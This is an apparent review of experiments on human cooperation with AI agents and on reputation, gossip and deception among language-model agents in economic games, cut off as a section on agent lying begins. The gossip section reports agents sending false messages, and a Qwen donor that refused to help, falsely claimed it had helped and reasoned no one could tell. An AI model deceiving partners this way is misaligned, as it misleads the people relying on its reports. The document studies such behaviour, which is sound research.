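People may treat an AI agent differently from another person even if both play the same way. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues call the tendency to cooperate less with machines the machine penalty. How an agent's designer should respond depends on the cause. If people don't trust machines to cooperate, an agent can earn their cooperation by being reliable. But if people exploit machines because they expect them to cooperate, being reliable makes an agent easier to exploit.

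### Expecting cooperation and not returning it

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these two explanations in *Algorithm exploitation*. Participants recruited online in the United States played a game once, either with another person or with an AI that the instructions described as developed to reason similarly to humans. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game and role, but it was not a language model. Participants also predicted what their partner would do.

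In this version of the Trust Game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so a player who expects the partner to defect does better by cooperating.

| Game | Expected cooperation from a person / an AI | Cooperated with a person / an AI |
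|---|---|---|
| Trust Game, second player | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

Participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, but in the first three games they cooperated with it significantly less. The clearest case is the Trust Game, where the second player's cooperation rate fell from 75% with a person to 34% with the AI. Distrust cannot explain this drop, because the second player already knows that the first has cooperated.

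The Stag Hunt results help rule out another explanation, that people mainly want to beat machines. A player who defects against a cooperator in Stag Hunt finishes ahead of the partner but earns 50 points instead of 100. Few participants did this, whether their partner was a human or an AI. Participants exploited the AI when doing so earned them more points, not to finish ahead of it.

The researchers also designed a game in which one player takes a risk purely to benefit the other, who can then split the money equally or keep all of it. When a person had taken the risk, 43% of participants split the money, compared with 22% when an AI had. Among participants who kept everything, those who had exploited an AI felt significantly less guilty than those who had exploited a person.

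People may be more willing to exploit a program than a person because doing so may not take money from anyone. Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust Game with an AI that earned money for an institution, and participants still exploited it. But they did not test an AI playing for a particular person, which would be closer to an agent that shops or negotiates for its owner.

The effect also varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the Trust Game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. As second players in the Trust Game, 56% of the Japanese participants cooperated with the AI and 66% with a person, a difference that could be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with the AI and with people at almost identical rates. Japanese participants who exploited the AI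 rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans. The experiment does not rule out that people in Japan cooperate slightly less with AI than with people, but it makes it seem less likely that the large gap among Americans is a fixed feature of how people treat machines.

### Programs that talked, and programs that extorted

Before language models, researchers had found that a program could get more cooperation by talking. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms for repeated games. The best, S++, soon learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but it reached mutual cooperation with people in fewer than 30% of rounds across four games. People did not consistently cooperate with one another either.

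They then gave S++ a list of ready-made messages and called the result S#. The program sent messages that matched the plan it was following and considered its partner's proposals when choosing its next plan. In the final study, 66 people played three repeated games on a screen that hid who their partner was. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants could not tell the program from a person. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* adds that S# often fails with people when it cannot communicate, though it does much better with similar machines.

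Hiding the partner's identity probably mattered. In 2019 Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues studied repeated games in which people learned that their partner was a machine, and Karpus and colleagues summarize the result as a collapse of cooperation. A designer would then have to choose between disclosing that an agent is a machine and getting people to cooperate with it.

A program can also try to force cooperation. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortionate strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which hold a player's gain over mutual defection at a fixed multiple of the partner's gain. In the running example, one such strategy cooperates five times out of seven after the partner has cooperated, and always defects after the partner has defected. A partner who always cooperates then averages 10/7, or about 1.43 points a round, and the extortioner averages 16/7,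 or about 2.29. Mutual defection pays 1 point, so the partner gains 3/7 over it and the extortioner gains 9/7, three times as much. The partner still earns more by cooperating than by defecting, so a partner who cared only about points would cooperate.

In 2014, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski matched people with extortionate and generous programs. The extortionate programs outscored each of their human partners, but people withheld some cooperation, which lowered their own scores and lowered the programs' scores more. The generous programs ended up earning more than the extortionate ones.

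### Selfish, cooperative and fair personas

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested whether a language model could avoid the penalty without hiding that it was an AI. Their 1,152 participants were students at five Chinese universities. Each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every round so that nobody could reward or punish a partner later. Each player sent two short messages before choosing whether to cooperate. Players earned 70 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10.

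The partner was either another student or GPT-4 with one of three personas, which differed only in a few sentences of the prompt:

- The cooperative agent's goal was to maximize its own payoff and its partner's.
- The selfish agent's only goal was its own payoff.
- The fair agent's goal was its own payoff too, but the prompt told it to care about fairness and about its partner, while putting its own interests somewhat first.

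The prompts did not tell any agent which move to choose or whether to keep its agreements. The table shows results for the half of the students who knew whether they were playing with people or machines. The first column of numbers compares the students' overall cooperation rate with the rate in human pairs. The last two columns show how often each side defected after agreeing to cooperate.

| Partner | Students' cooperation, compared with human pairs | Rounds with an agreement | Agreements broken by the student | Agreements broken by the agent |
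|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | – | 75.5% | 45.2% | – |
| Fair agent | −3.8 points | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% |
| Cooperative agent | −16.9 points | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% |
| Selfish agent | −26.5 points | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% |

Only the fair agent got about as much cooperation as another student did. The difference of 3.8 points could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with the fair agent getting up to 13 points less cooperation than a student.

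Wang and colleagues attribute the fair agent's success to its reciprocating much as people do, which includes breaking agreements that seem risky or unfair. The surveys offer some support. Students who played with the fair agent gave the highest estimates of how often other students cooperated, and these estimates were the best predictor of a student's own cooperation. Students who played with the cooperative agent were split between expecting others to return its cooperation and expecting them to exploit it. They rated it more trustworthy than the fair agent but less intelligent, and perceived intelligence also predicted cooperation with agents.

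Whether breaking promises helped is less clear. The researchers varied the agent's persona, which changed its messages and how often it reached an agreement, as well as how often it broke one. At the rates in the table, a student would have seen the fair agent break slightly less than one agreement in ten rounds. Both players chose at the same time, so the fair agent could not respond to a defection in the same round. If its occasional defections raised cooperation, it must have been by changing what students expected from later partners.

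The location of the sessions is a bigger problem. Among students who knew what their partners were, the human pairs and the groups with cooperative and selfish agents all played in Kunming, but the group with the fair agent played in Xi'an. The absence of a penalty for the fair agent therefore comes from comparing students in Xi'an with human pairs in Kunming, whereas the penalty for the cooperative agent was found within Kunming. Students in Xi'an may be more cooperative in general, or more willing to cooperate with machines.

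The fair persona made people treat the agent more like a person, but it did not stop them from exploiting it. Students broke 57% of their agreements with the fair agent, which kept about 90% of its own, and 45% of their agreements with each other. Matching the cooperation rate in human pairs is therefore a modest success for an agent that kept its agreements far more often than students did, and the rates were similar partly because the agent reached more agreements. If the two sides broke agreements independently of each other, a student earned about 71 points per agreement and the fair agent about 38, slightly less than the 40 it would have earned from mutual defection.

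The other half of the students knew only that each partner might be a person or a machine. For them, the shortfall was smaller, at 6 points for the cooperative agent and 12.5 for the selfish one. The 6-point shortfall was significant in one statistical test but not another. Even without clear labels, these students could usually tell which kind of partner they had.

Removing the labels may also make people cooperate less with each other. Human pairs reached agreements in 67% of rounds without labels, compared with 75.5% with them, and broke 54.5% of their agreements without labels, compared with 45% with them. This fits the fear of Karpus and colleagues that people who are unsure whether a partner is human might treat other people worse. But the two groups also played in different cities, so the comparison is only suggestive.

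### Repeated games with GPT-5.2

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tested partners who met again and could retaliate. The 234 participants, students at two British universities, each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, totaling 30 rounds. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, and after each round the game continued with probability δ = 0.8. By the formula from the first section, reciprocal cooperation needs a δ of only 7/20, or 0.35.

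Three groups played with GPT-5.2 and knew that their partner was an AI chatbot. One group could not chat, one could chat before the first round of each game, and one could chat before every round. GPT-5.2 started each game with no memory of the earlier ones. A fourth group played with other students and could chat before every round.

| Partner and communication | Participants' cooperation, all rounds | Games in which cooperation broke down |
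|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat per game | 84% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2, chat every round | 85% | 32% |
| Another student, chat every round | 76% | – |

A single chat raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further chats added almost nothing. The increase appeared in the first round of each game, before either player had seen what the other did. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of roughly 90% or more of games with or without chat, so the chat mostly changed what people did.

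When cooperation broke down, the person had usually defected first (in 99.6% of breakdowns without chat, 81.5% with one chat and 95% with chat every round). Without chat, GPT-5.2 nearly always retaliated, for an average of 2.4 rounds and often until the game ended. People were more forgiving, punishing 32% to 72% of defections, depending on the group, for an average of 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. Chatting every round shortened punishment, so it helped players repair the relationship, even though it hardly changed the overall cooperation rate.

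When participants could chat with their partner every round, they cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another student. The difference was borderline significant overall and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that there was no machine penalty once people could communicate.

No human pairs played without chat, so it isn't known whether these students would have cooperated more with a person than with GPT-5.2 when neither could communicate. The experiment therefore cannot show that communication removed a penalty. The two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 were also at Lancaster and the other two at Birmingham, so the effects of chat and of the partner's identity are both comparisons between universities. The student populations are similar, and the choice of site probably doesn't explain a gap of 35 points, but it might explain a gap of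 8.

### Strategies, promises and threats

To find out how people were playing, the researchers estimated what mixture of six strategies would best explain their moves.

| Strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Student, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
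| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Two others | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

Of the other two strategies, one repeats a successful move and changes an unsuccessful one, and the other punishes a defection for two rounds.

Chat almost eliminated permanent defection. With chat every round, the most common strategy towards another student was tit-for-tat, and towards GPT-5.2 it was unconditional cooperation. Unconditional cooperation would be the opposite of exploitation, but more than half of the estimated strategies towards GPT-5.2 in that group were still conditional. The strategies are also hard to tell apart when nearly everyone cooperates, because always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all produce the same moves until somebody defects. Only 16% of the rounds in this group came after a defection, compared with 28.5% in the human pairs. Tit-for-tat was significantly less common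 towards GPT-5.2 than towards students, but the increase in unconditional cooperation was not quite significant.

The same caution applies to a finding about promises and threats. Anwar and Georgalos report that participants kept 94–98% of their promises to return cooperation but carried out only half of their threats to punish. These figures combine messages from people and GPT-5.2, which wrote nearly all of them. When they could chat every round, GPT-5.2 made a threat in 64% of its turns, while people did so in fewer than 2% of theirs. People can have made at most 14 of the 108 threats in the calculation.

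The result is mainly about GPT-5.2, which often threatened to retaliate and then cooperated with a player who had just defected. These threats may not have been bluffs. After a player defects, GPT-5.2 might write that it will defect if the player does so again. It could then cooperate in the next round without contradicting that threat, but the calculation would count the threat as not carried out.

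The human pairs provide better evidence about people's own promises. Students who promised to cooperate did so 85% of the time, compared with about 78% for students who made no such promise. A promise therefore helps predict what a person will do next, but not much better than that person's general tendency to cooperate does.

People also talked differently to GPT-5.2 than to other students. Messages between students were usually about two words long. In the groups with chat every round, people discussed payoffs in 14% of their turns with GPT-5.2 and 5.5% with another student. This may be because GPT-5.2 wrote long messages about strategy and people responded in kind.

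Anwar and Georgalos think one chat was enough because GPT-5.2 was so predictable that there was little left to discuss. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler, in which chatting every round raised cooperation between people by 11 points more than a single chat did. But players in that experiment saw a wrong report of their partner's move one time in ten, so they could mistake cooperation for defection, which gives people more to discuss with any kind of partner.

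### Why the results differ

The most important difference is whether the partner can respond. In the games run by Karpus and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, a person who exploited the AI never met it again. GPT-5.2 could retaliate, and usually did when it could not chat. With the payoffs used by Anwar and Georgalos, a player facing grim trigger can expect 150 points from steady cooperation and 105 from defecting at the start. Against tit-for-tat, a single defection gains 7 points at once and loses an expected 24 in the next round. A selfish person who understands this will cooperate with GPT-5.2 even without any concern for it. The same people could well cooperate often in the repeated games and exploit the AI heavily in the one-shot games.

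Against a partner who always cooperates, permanent defection would be worth 37 / 0.2 = 185, more than the 150 for cooperating. Some participants may have faced such a partner. Tit-for-tat was the best fit for GPT-5.2's moves in every group, but with chat every round, an estimated 23% of its play fitted unconditional cooperation. Because so few people defected, it is unclear from this estimate whether GPT-5.2 would have kept cooperating with a persistent defector. A language model that did so might get much less cooperation from people, and it would lose to an agent trained to exploit it.

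Without chat, people in the repeated game cooperated only about half the time, even though defecting was costing many of them money. Mutual cooperation rose with experience, from 34% of rounds in the first three games to 52% in the last three. Chat may have let people see at once what they would otherwise have had to learn by being punished. It can't help in the same way in a one-shot game, where knowing that the partner will cooperate doesn't make cooperation profitable. The cooperative persona of Wang and colleagues was an extreme case. It talked well and always kept its agreements, but its partners still defected most of the time.

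According to Anwar and Georgalos, however, Paweł Niszczota and colleagues found in 2025 that communication increases cooperation with language models in one-shot games too. People may therefore feel some obligation towards an AI, even if it is weaker or less common than towards other people.

The effect of telling people that their partner is an AI varies across experiments. Anwar and Georgalos cite several, including two from 2025 by Dvorak and colleagues and by Christoph Engel and colleagues, in which people cooperated less when they knew. Yet in their own experiment all participants knew, and cooperation was above 80% when chat was allowed. Hiding that an agent is an AI seems less necessary when the agent has announced a rule and can enforce it.

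People can still apply different standards to human and language model partners when they cooperate with both at equal rates. The fair persona kept far more of its agreements than students did, and GPT-5.2 rarely defected first. If people simply returned what they received, both agents should have got clearly more cooperation than a human partner. Wang and colleagues also found that, among students who expected others to cooperate 40–60% of the time, those with human partners cooperated more than those with any of the three agents. Some of the machine penalty may remain in these experiments, offset by the agents' better behaviour.

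### Groups of people and agents

All of these experiments paired one person with one partner at a time. With more players, an agent loses much of its ability to respond to a particular defector. In the three-player public goods game from the first section, an agent might play with one person who contributes and another who free rides. If the agent stops contributing in response, the contributor and the free rider each lose half a unit.

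A few well-placed agents might still help people cooperate with each other. Karpus and colleagues mention experiments by Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis, published in 2017 and 2020, in which a few bots helped groups of people coordinate and cooperate. Those bots predate today's chatbots, and the benefit was better cooperation among the people, which is different from willingness to cooperate with a bot.

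Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2025 experiment by Ashley Harrell and Margaret Traeger, which found that cooperation or defection between people and bots carried over into how people later treated one another. Someone who gets used to exploiting an agent that never objects could become a worse partner to other people.

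## Reputation and gossip

A person who exploits an AI agent and never meets it again may still end up worse off if later partners learn of the exploitation and respond. This is called indirect reciprocity, and it requires someone to observe an action, judge it by a norm and pass the judgement on, and a later partner to act on that judgement.

### The donor game

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donor game. Each round pairs players at random, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or refuse and pay nothing. Partners do not meet again, so the recipient cannot repay the donor. With c = 1 and b = 2, the running example is equivalent to two donor games played at once, one in each direction.

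Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara all start with good reputations. Ben refuses to help Ann, so Cara refuses to help Ben. Ann then has to decide whether to help Cara.

The simplest norm, image scoring, counts helping as good and refusing as bad, whoever the recipient is. Cara's refusal looks the same as Ben's, so Ann refuses too, and all three now have bad names. Cara could have avoided this by helping Ben, giving up 1 to keep a good name worth 2. Image scoring therefore gives players a reason to help defectors.

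*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes a remedy by the economist Robert Sugden. Under his standing norm, players lose their good standing only by refusing to help someone in good standing. Cara keeps hers, and Ann helps her, as long as Ann knows that the person Cara refused was Ben.

The best-known norms agree that helping a good player is good and refusing one is bad, but they differ on how to judge actions toward bad players. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compared four of these norms in a simulated population of 100 players who tended to imitate whoever earned more. The benefit of helping was five times the cost, and everyone agreed on each player's reputation.

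| Norm | Helping a bad player | Refusing a bad player | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Under stern judging, the subtler free riders described in the first section, who help defectors, also get a bad reputation. Under shunning, anyone who meets a bad player gets a bad reputation whatever they do, so bad reputations spread.

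### Ten generations of agents

In an early experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether language model agents would develop such norms by themselves. Twelve agents each wrote a strategy, started with 10 units, and played 12 rounds. Donors could give away any share of their units, and the recipient received double that amount. The six agents with the most units survived to the next generation, where six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

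A donor could see what the recipient had last given and to whom, what that person had given before, and so on for up to three steps, which is enough to tell Cara from Ben.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Cooperation grew in three of the five Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs. The first generation gave away at least 50% on average in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the two where cooperation failed. Some Gemini 1.5 Flash runs improved for a while and then collapsed, and GPT-4o declined in all five. Early generosity may decide the outcome, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

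When donors saw only one step back, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. This could mean that the agents used the longer history to excuse justified refusals, but Vallinder and Hughes note that it may just have shown them how generous the population was. One strategy they print, from a tenth-generation Claude agent, fits the second explanation better. The agent gave 19% plus a weighted average of past donations, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own donation, 19% on that of the recipient's earlier partner, and 5% on the one before that. Leaving out the last term, a recipient who had given 30% would get about 57% if their partner had been generous (giving 80%) and about 44% if their partner had been a miser (giving 10%). Cara would therefore get less than Ben, which is the opposite of what the standing norm requires.

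The growth may also not have come from selection. New Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors they had learned from, and the design could not rule out this tendency as the cause. For this reason, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a condition without selection to its own experiment.

### Gossip instead of records

Vallinder and Hughes had the software report past donations accurately. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents learn about strangers only from what other agents write. After each encounter, the recipient chooses a tone (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a short public message about the donor. Later donors read all the messages and their own memories, and reflect before they act. The prompt describes every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational.

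Such an agent has a reason to care about gossip if it will need help later. Players alternate between giving and receiving, so a donor who helps pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c again, and so on. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, this is worth

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

A donor who refuses to help gets 0 from then on if everyone refuses them in return, so helping is at least as good when γ ≥ c/b. Zhu and colleagues prove that selfish players always defect if nobody gossips or if they know which round is the last. Universal defection is still an equilibrium with gossip. Recipients neither gain nor lose by telling the truth, so honest gossip is possible but not rewarded.

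The strategy in their proof has the same flaw as image scoring. Donors refuse anybody with a reported defection, and recipients report every refusal as a defection. A donor with a clean record who refuses a defector therefore loses that record, and would do better to help. The proof omits this case. A norm that excuses such refusals would remove the problem, and agents can express such a norm in free text. But only the recipient witnesses the refusal, and a defector has little reason to write that it was deserved.

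In the experiments, the benefit was 5 and the cost 1, so the threshold for γ was 0.2. The agents played with γ = 0.99. Nine agents played the donor game, and each pair met once. The table gives cooperation rates averaged over five runs. In the last two columns, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | 0 or 1, agreed meaning | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning |
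|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 99% | 20% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 81% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 47% | 26% |

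Gossip increased cooperation for every model, but not always because the agents understood its value. GPT-4o Mini cooperated almost as often when it knew which round was the last as when it didn't, and it cooperated every time at γ = 0.1, where helping brings no net benefit. DeepSeek's reasoning mode cooperated 0% of the time at γ = 0.1, 80% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.99, which fits the threshold.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate when it is in their interest. The best test of this is DeepSeek-V3.1, which they ran both with and without reasoning. It behaved similarly in both modes in the donor game. In a second game, where both players chose simultaneously, as in the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning raised cooperation under gossip from 68% to 100%. Kimi and Qwen, which the researchers also class as reasoning models, cooperated less in the donor game than three of the four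 chat models, though their results varied widely between runs.

The researchers also simulated a market in which sellers could save money by supplying poor goods. DeepSeek's reasoning mode supplied high-quality goods 11% of the time without reviews and 99% of the time with them. GPT-4o Mini earned no more with reviews than without. In an investment game, gossip raised the share that DeepSeek's reasoning mode invested from zero to 70%, but Kimi invested nothing with or without gossip.

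The signals of 0 and 1 show that shared meaning is the part of gossip that matters most. When the agents knew that 1 meant approval, four of the eight models cooperated about as much as with full messages, or slightly more. Without that convention, o4-mini's cooperation rate fell from 99% to 20%, and one of its donors reasoned that a signal nobody could interpret would bring no future benefit. Language models already learn a shared meaning for words such as "praise" and "criticism" in training, so their prior knowledge helps directly here.

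Two other ablations had mixed results. Without the reflection step, Kimi and Qwen stopped cooperating altogether, while the other six models cooperated at least 97% of the time. Without instructions on how to reason about equilibria, Gemini's cooperation rate rose from 60% to 91% and Llama's fell from 94% to 58%. In every gossip condition, the prompt mentioned that future agents might act on past messages, so the agents did not have to discover the idea of reputation.

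These results are much stronger than those of CoopEval, where public records helped only a little. One possible reason is that recipients gained five times what helpers gave up, compared with twice in CoopEval. Another is that Zhu and colleagues tested one model at a time, while CoopEval mixed models that defected early with others that might have cooperated.

### False gossip

The agents sent some false messages even though nobody had asked them to lie. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and a Qwen agent accused a donor who had helped of defecting. Zhu and colleagues also added two colluders who always defected, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

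Letting donors report on themselves did more damage. Recipients still published their own reports, but cooperation fell from 94% to 15% with Llama, from 73% to 22% with Kimi, and from 69% to zero with Qwen. One Qwen donor refused to help, claimed to have helped, and reasoned that others would not know which report to believe. DeepSeek's reasoning mode still cooperated every time and always reported truthfully. Zhu and colleagues call the system robust to false self-reports, but this is true for at most five of the eight models.

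False accusations can do more lasting harm than false praise. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled three-player public goods games and found 128 norms that sustain cooperation especially well. With 12 of these norms, a population with too many bad reputations can get stuck in universal distrust, because players with bad reputations rarely meet enough good partners to redeem themselves. This happens only if players are mistakenly judged bad much more often than they are mistakenly judged good. Mistakenly judging a few players good can help such a population recover.

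### Reputation against other evidence

Agents often have evidence about a partner besides its reputation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the influence of reputation, behaviour and facial expression. Models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with scripted partners. The prompt either described the partner as cooperative or competitive, based on a questionnaire, or gave no information about it. The partner then played either generously or extortionately, and after each round the model saw a picture of the partner's face. Cooperative faces showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the model, while competitive faces showed the reverse.

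The table shows the share of the variation in cooperation that each factor explains once the other factors are set aside. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with the same design.

| | Strategy | Reputation | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.957 | 0.166 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.318 | 0.142 | 0.114 |
| GPT-4o | 0.717 | 0.660 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.954 | 0.385 | 0.009 |
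| Gemini 3 | 0.863 | 0.238 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.685 | 0.248 | 0.011 |
| People | 0.183 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The partner's actual play had the largest effect on every model. The three newer models, which reason before they answer, cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. They cooperated 61.9% of the time when the partner had a good reputation and 41.5% when it was bad. Faces influenced the older models but had no significant overall effect on the newer ones. The human figures are low partly because people vary more from one another than runs of the same model do, so these figures don't show that people care less about reputation.

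In the last round with a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more often when the partner's face was cooperative.

The newer models also understood the payoffs better. In a control game where cooperating is best whatever the partner does, they always cooperated, while the older models did so only about 60% of the time. But the two groups differ in training as well as in reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning alone caused the change.

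The partner's reputation in this experiment was an assigned label, not one earned through past behavior, and the models had no reputation of their own to protect. The experiment therefore measured only sensitivity to a partner's reputation, which *SODE* (2026), a framework for testing language model agents, treats as a separate trait from concern for one's own image.

### A reward for keeping up with the group

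Designers can also build concern for one's own reputation into a reward. The agents in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* are small neural networks that learn to play Cleanup with the reward

r = r_env − α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

where r_env is the reward from the game, c is how much the agent has recently cleaned, and c̄ is the group's average. Each step of cleaning adds 1 to c, which shrinks by 3% per step, so the group half forgets a contribution after about 23 steps. On average α is 2.71 and β is 0.18, so cleaning one unit less than average costs the agent 15 times as much as cleaning one unit more.

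The formula resembles inequity aversion but compares contributions instead of incomes, so it responds to conduct. If nobody cleans, everybody matches the average and nobody is penalized. The added term therefore cannot start the cleaning, but once one agent cleans, it puts pressure on the others to follow. It also offers little protection against a free rider. If four agents clean equally and the fifth never does, each of the four is above the average by a fifth of its own contribution, and because β is small, each loses little reward by tolerating the free rider.

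To compare the agents with people, the researchers had 120 participants play in groups of five. In half of the episodes, each player had a different colour and everyone could see how much the others had recently cleaned. In the other half, the other players all looked alike and the screen hid their contributions. Both people and trained agents cleaned more, and their groups earned more, when players were identifiable. Identifiable players were also more likely to take turns at cleaning, and groups that took turns more often earned more.

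The model matches the direction of these effects, but the researchers did not fit it to their size, and people and agents played with different game settings. Part of the match also follows from the model's design. In the anonymous condition, the researchers added heavy noise to the information about contributions that the agents' reputation term depends on. For people, the condition removed both identities and contribution levels, so it is unclear which of the two mattered. The agents also knew from the start that cleaning earns a good reputation. In an unfamiliar game, a language model might be able to identify which actions do so.

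### New names

Agents in the donor games of Vallinder and Hughes and of Zhu and colleagues could not change their names, but an agent on the open internet might be able to. Suppose that c = 1, b = 2 and newcomers start with a good name. An agent that refuses to help and then takes a new name before its turn to receive earns 2 every two rounds, while an honest agent earns 1. Changing names in this way stops being profitable only if a new name costs more than the 1 that the agent saves by refusing.

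The other option is to distrust newcomers, which also penalizes honest ones. People may take a middle course. In the experiment in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, participants gave neutral ratings to recipients they had no information about. Cooperation fell in the anonymous episodes of Cleanup, which are the closest test of what happens when names carry no information.

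### Judges with different norms

Pires and colleagues also asked 21 language models to judge donors in 43,200 short scenarios. Almost all the models approved of helping good recipients and condemned refusing them. Most approved of helping bad recipients too, but the models disagreed about refusing them. Earlier models tended to condemn such refusals, as in image scoring, while later ones moved towards simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. In nearly all the models, judgements also shifted with the gender and cultural background that the characters' names suggested, and shifted more with the topic of the scenario.

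Such disagreements matter most when there is no shared record. In a second simulation, where each player formed a private opinion of the others, Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced almost no cooperation, although it had worked best with public reputations. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about Ben will also disagree about Cara, so one error leads to more. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring, produced moderate cooperation with both public and private reputations.

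Copies of a single model may therefore cooperate well partly because they judge alike. Vallinder and Hughes list their single-model populations as a limitation, and a mixed population could behave more like the one with private opinions. Copies would also tend to share mistakes, so if one copy misjudges an agent, all the others might misjudge it too.

In three-player public goods games, the 128 most successful norms that Wei and colleagues found all require players with good reputations to contribute if both partners have good reputations, and to hold back if exactly one has a bad reputation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to approve of contributing and condemn holding back, whoever the partners were. When told in the prompt that the norm should resist free riders, the models more often accepted holding back when both partners had bad reputations, but only occasionally when just one did.

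People do not clearly follow any of these norms. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* reports that people judge refusing to help a defector as neither good nor bad. Pires and colleagues asked the models to choose between good and bad, so the models could not have given that answer. If a model that follows image scoring wrote the reviews in a market, a person who refused to deal with a cheat would get a bad reputation that other people might think undeserved. Telling the model to maximize cooperation would make this more likely, because that instruction moved every model that Pires and colleagues tested with it towards image scoring.

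## Broken promises and deception

Gossip and reviews describe what a player has already done. Players can also announce what they will do next, which could help a partner who has no record of their past behavior. Whether the partner should believe an announcement depends on what the speaker gains from being believed.

### When a message can be believed

Suppose a driver wants to avoid a crash and announces that she will keep left. She wants the other driver to believe her only if she means it, so her message is informative. In the running example, B gains from A's cooperation whether or not B intends to cooperate in return, so A learns nothing from B's promise to cooperate.

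Many situations lie between these two. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that messages can still carry some information when interests partly agree, but get vaguer as interests diverge. An adviser who wants a client to spend slightly more than is good for the client can credibly recommend "a little" or "a lot", but not an exact sum, because the client would expect the adviser to inflate it.

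Repeated play also gives speakers a reason to keep their word. In the repeated games between people and GPT-5.2, most promises to return cooperation were kept.

### Statements, promises and plans

A false statement gets an existing fact wrong, as when the small model in Trust-and-Split claims that scissors beat rock. A speaker breaks a promise by announcing one action and later taking another. The speaker may have meant the promise and then changed course. In a planned deception, the speaker already intends to do something else when making the announcement, so an observer must know the intention as well as the outcome to identify it.

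Intentions are hard to establish in software, so *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or goals of its own.

### Asking agents for their plans

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tried to record intentions by asking for them. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of a game, and each round went as follows:

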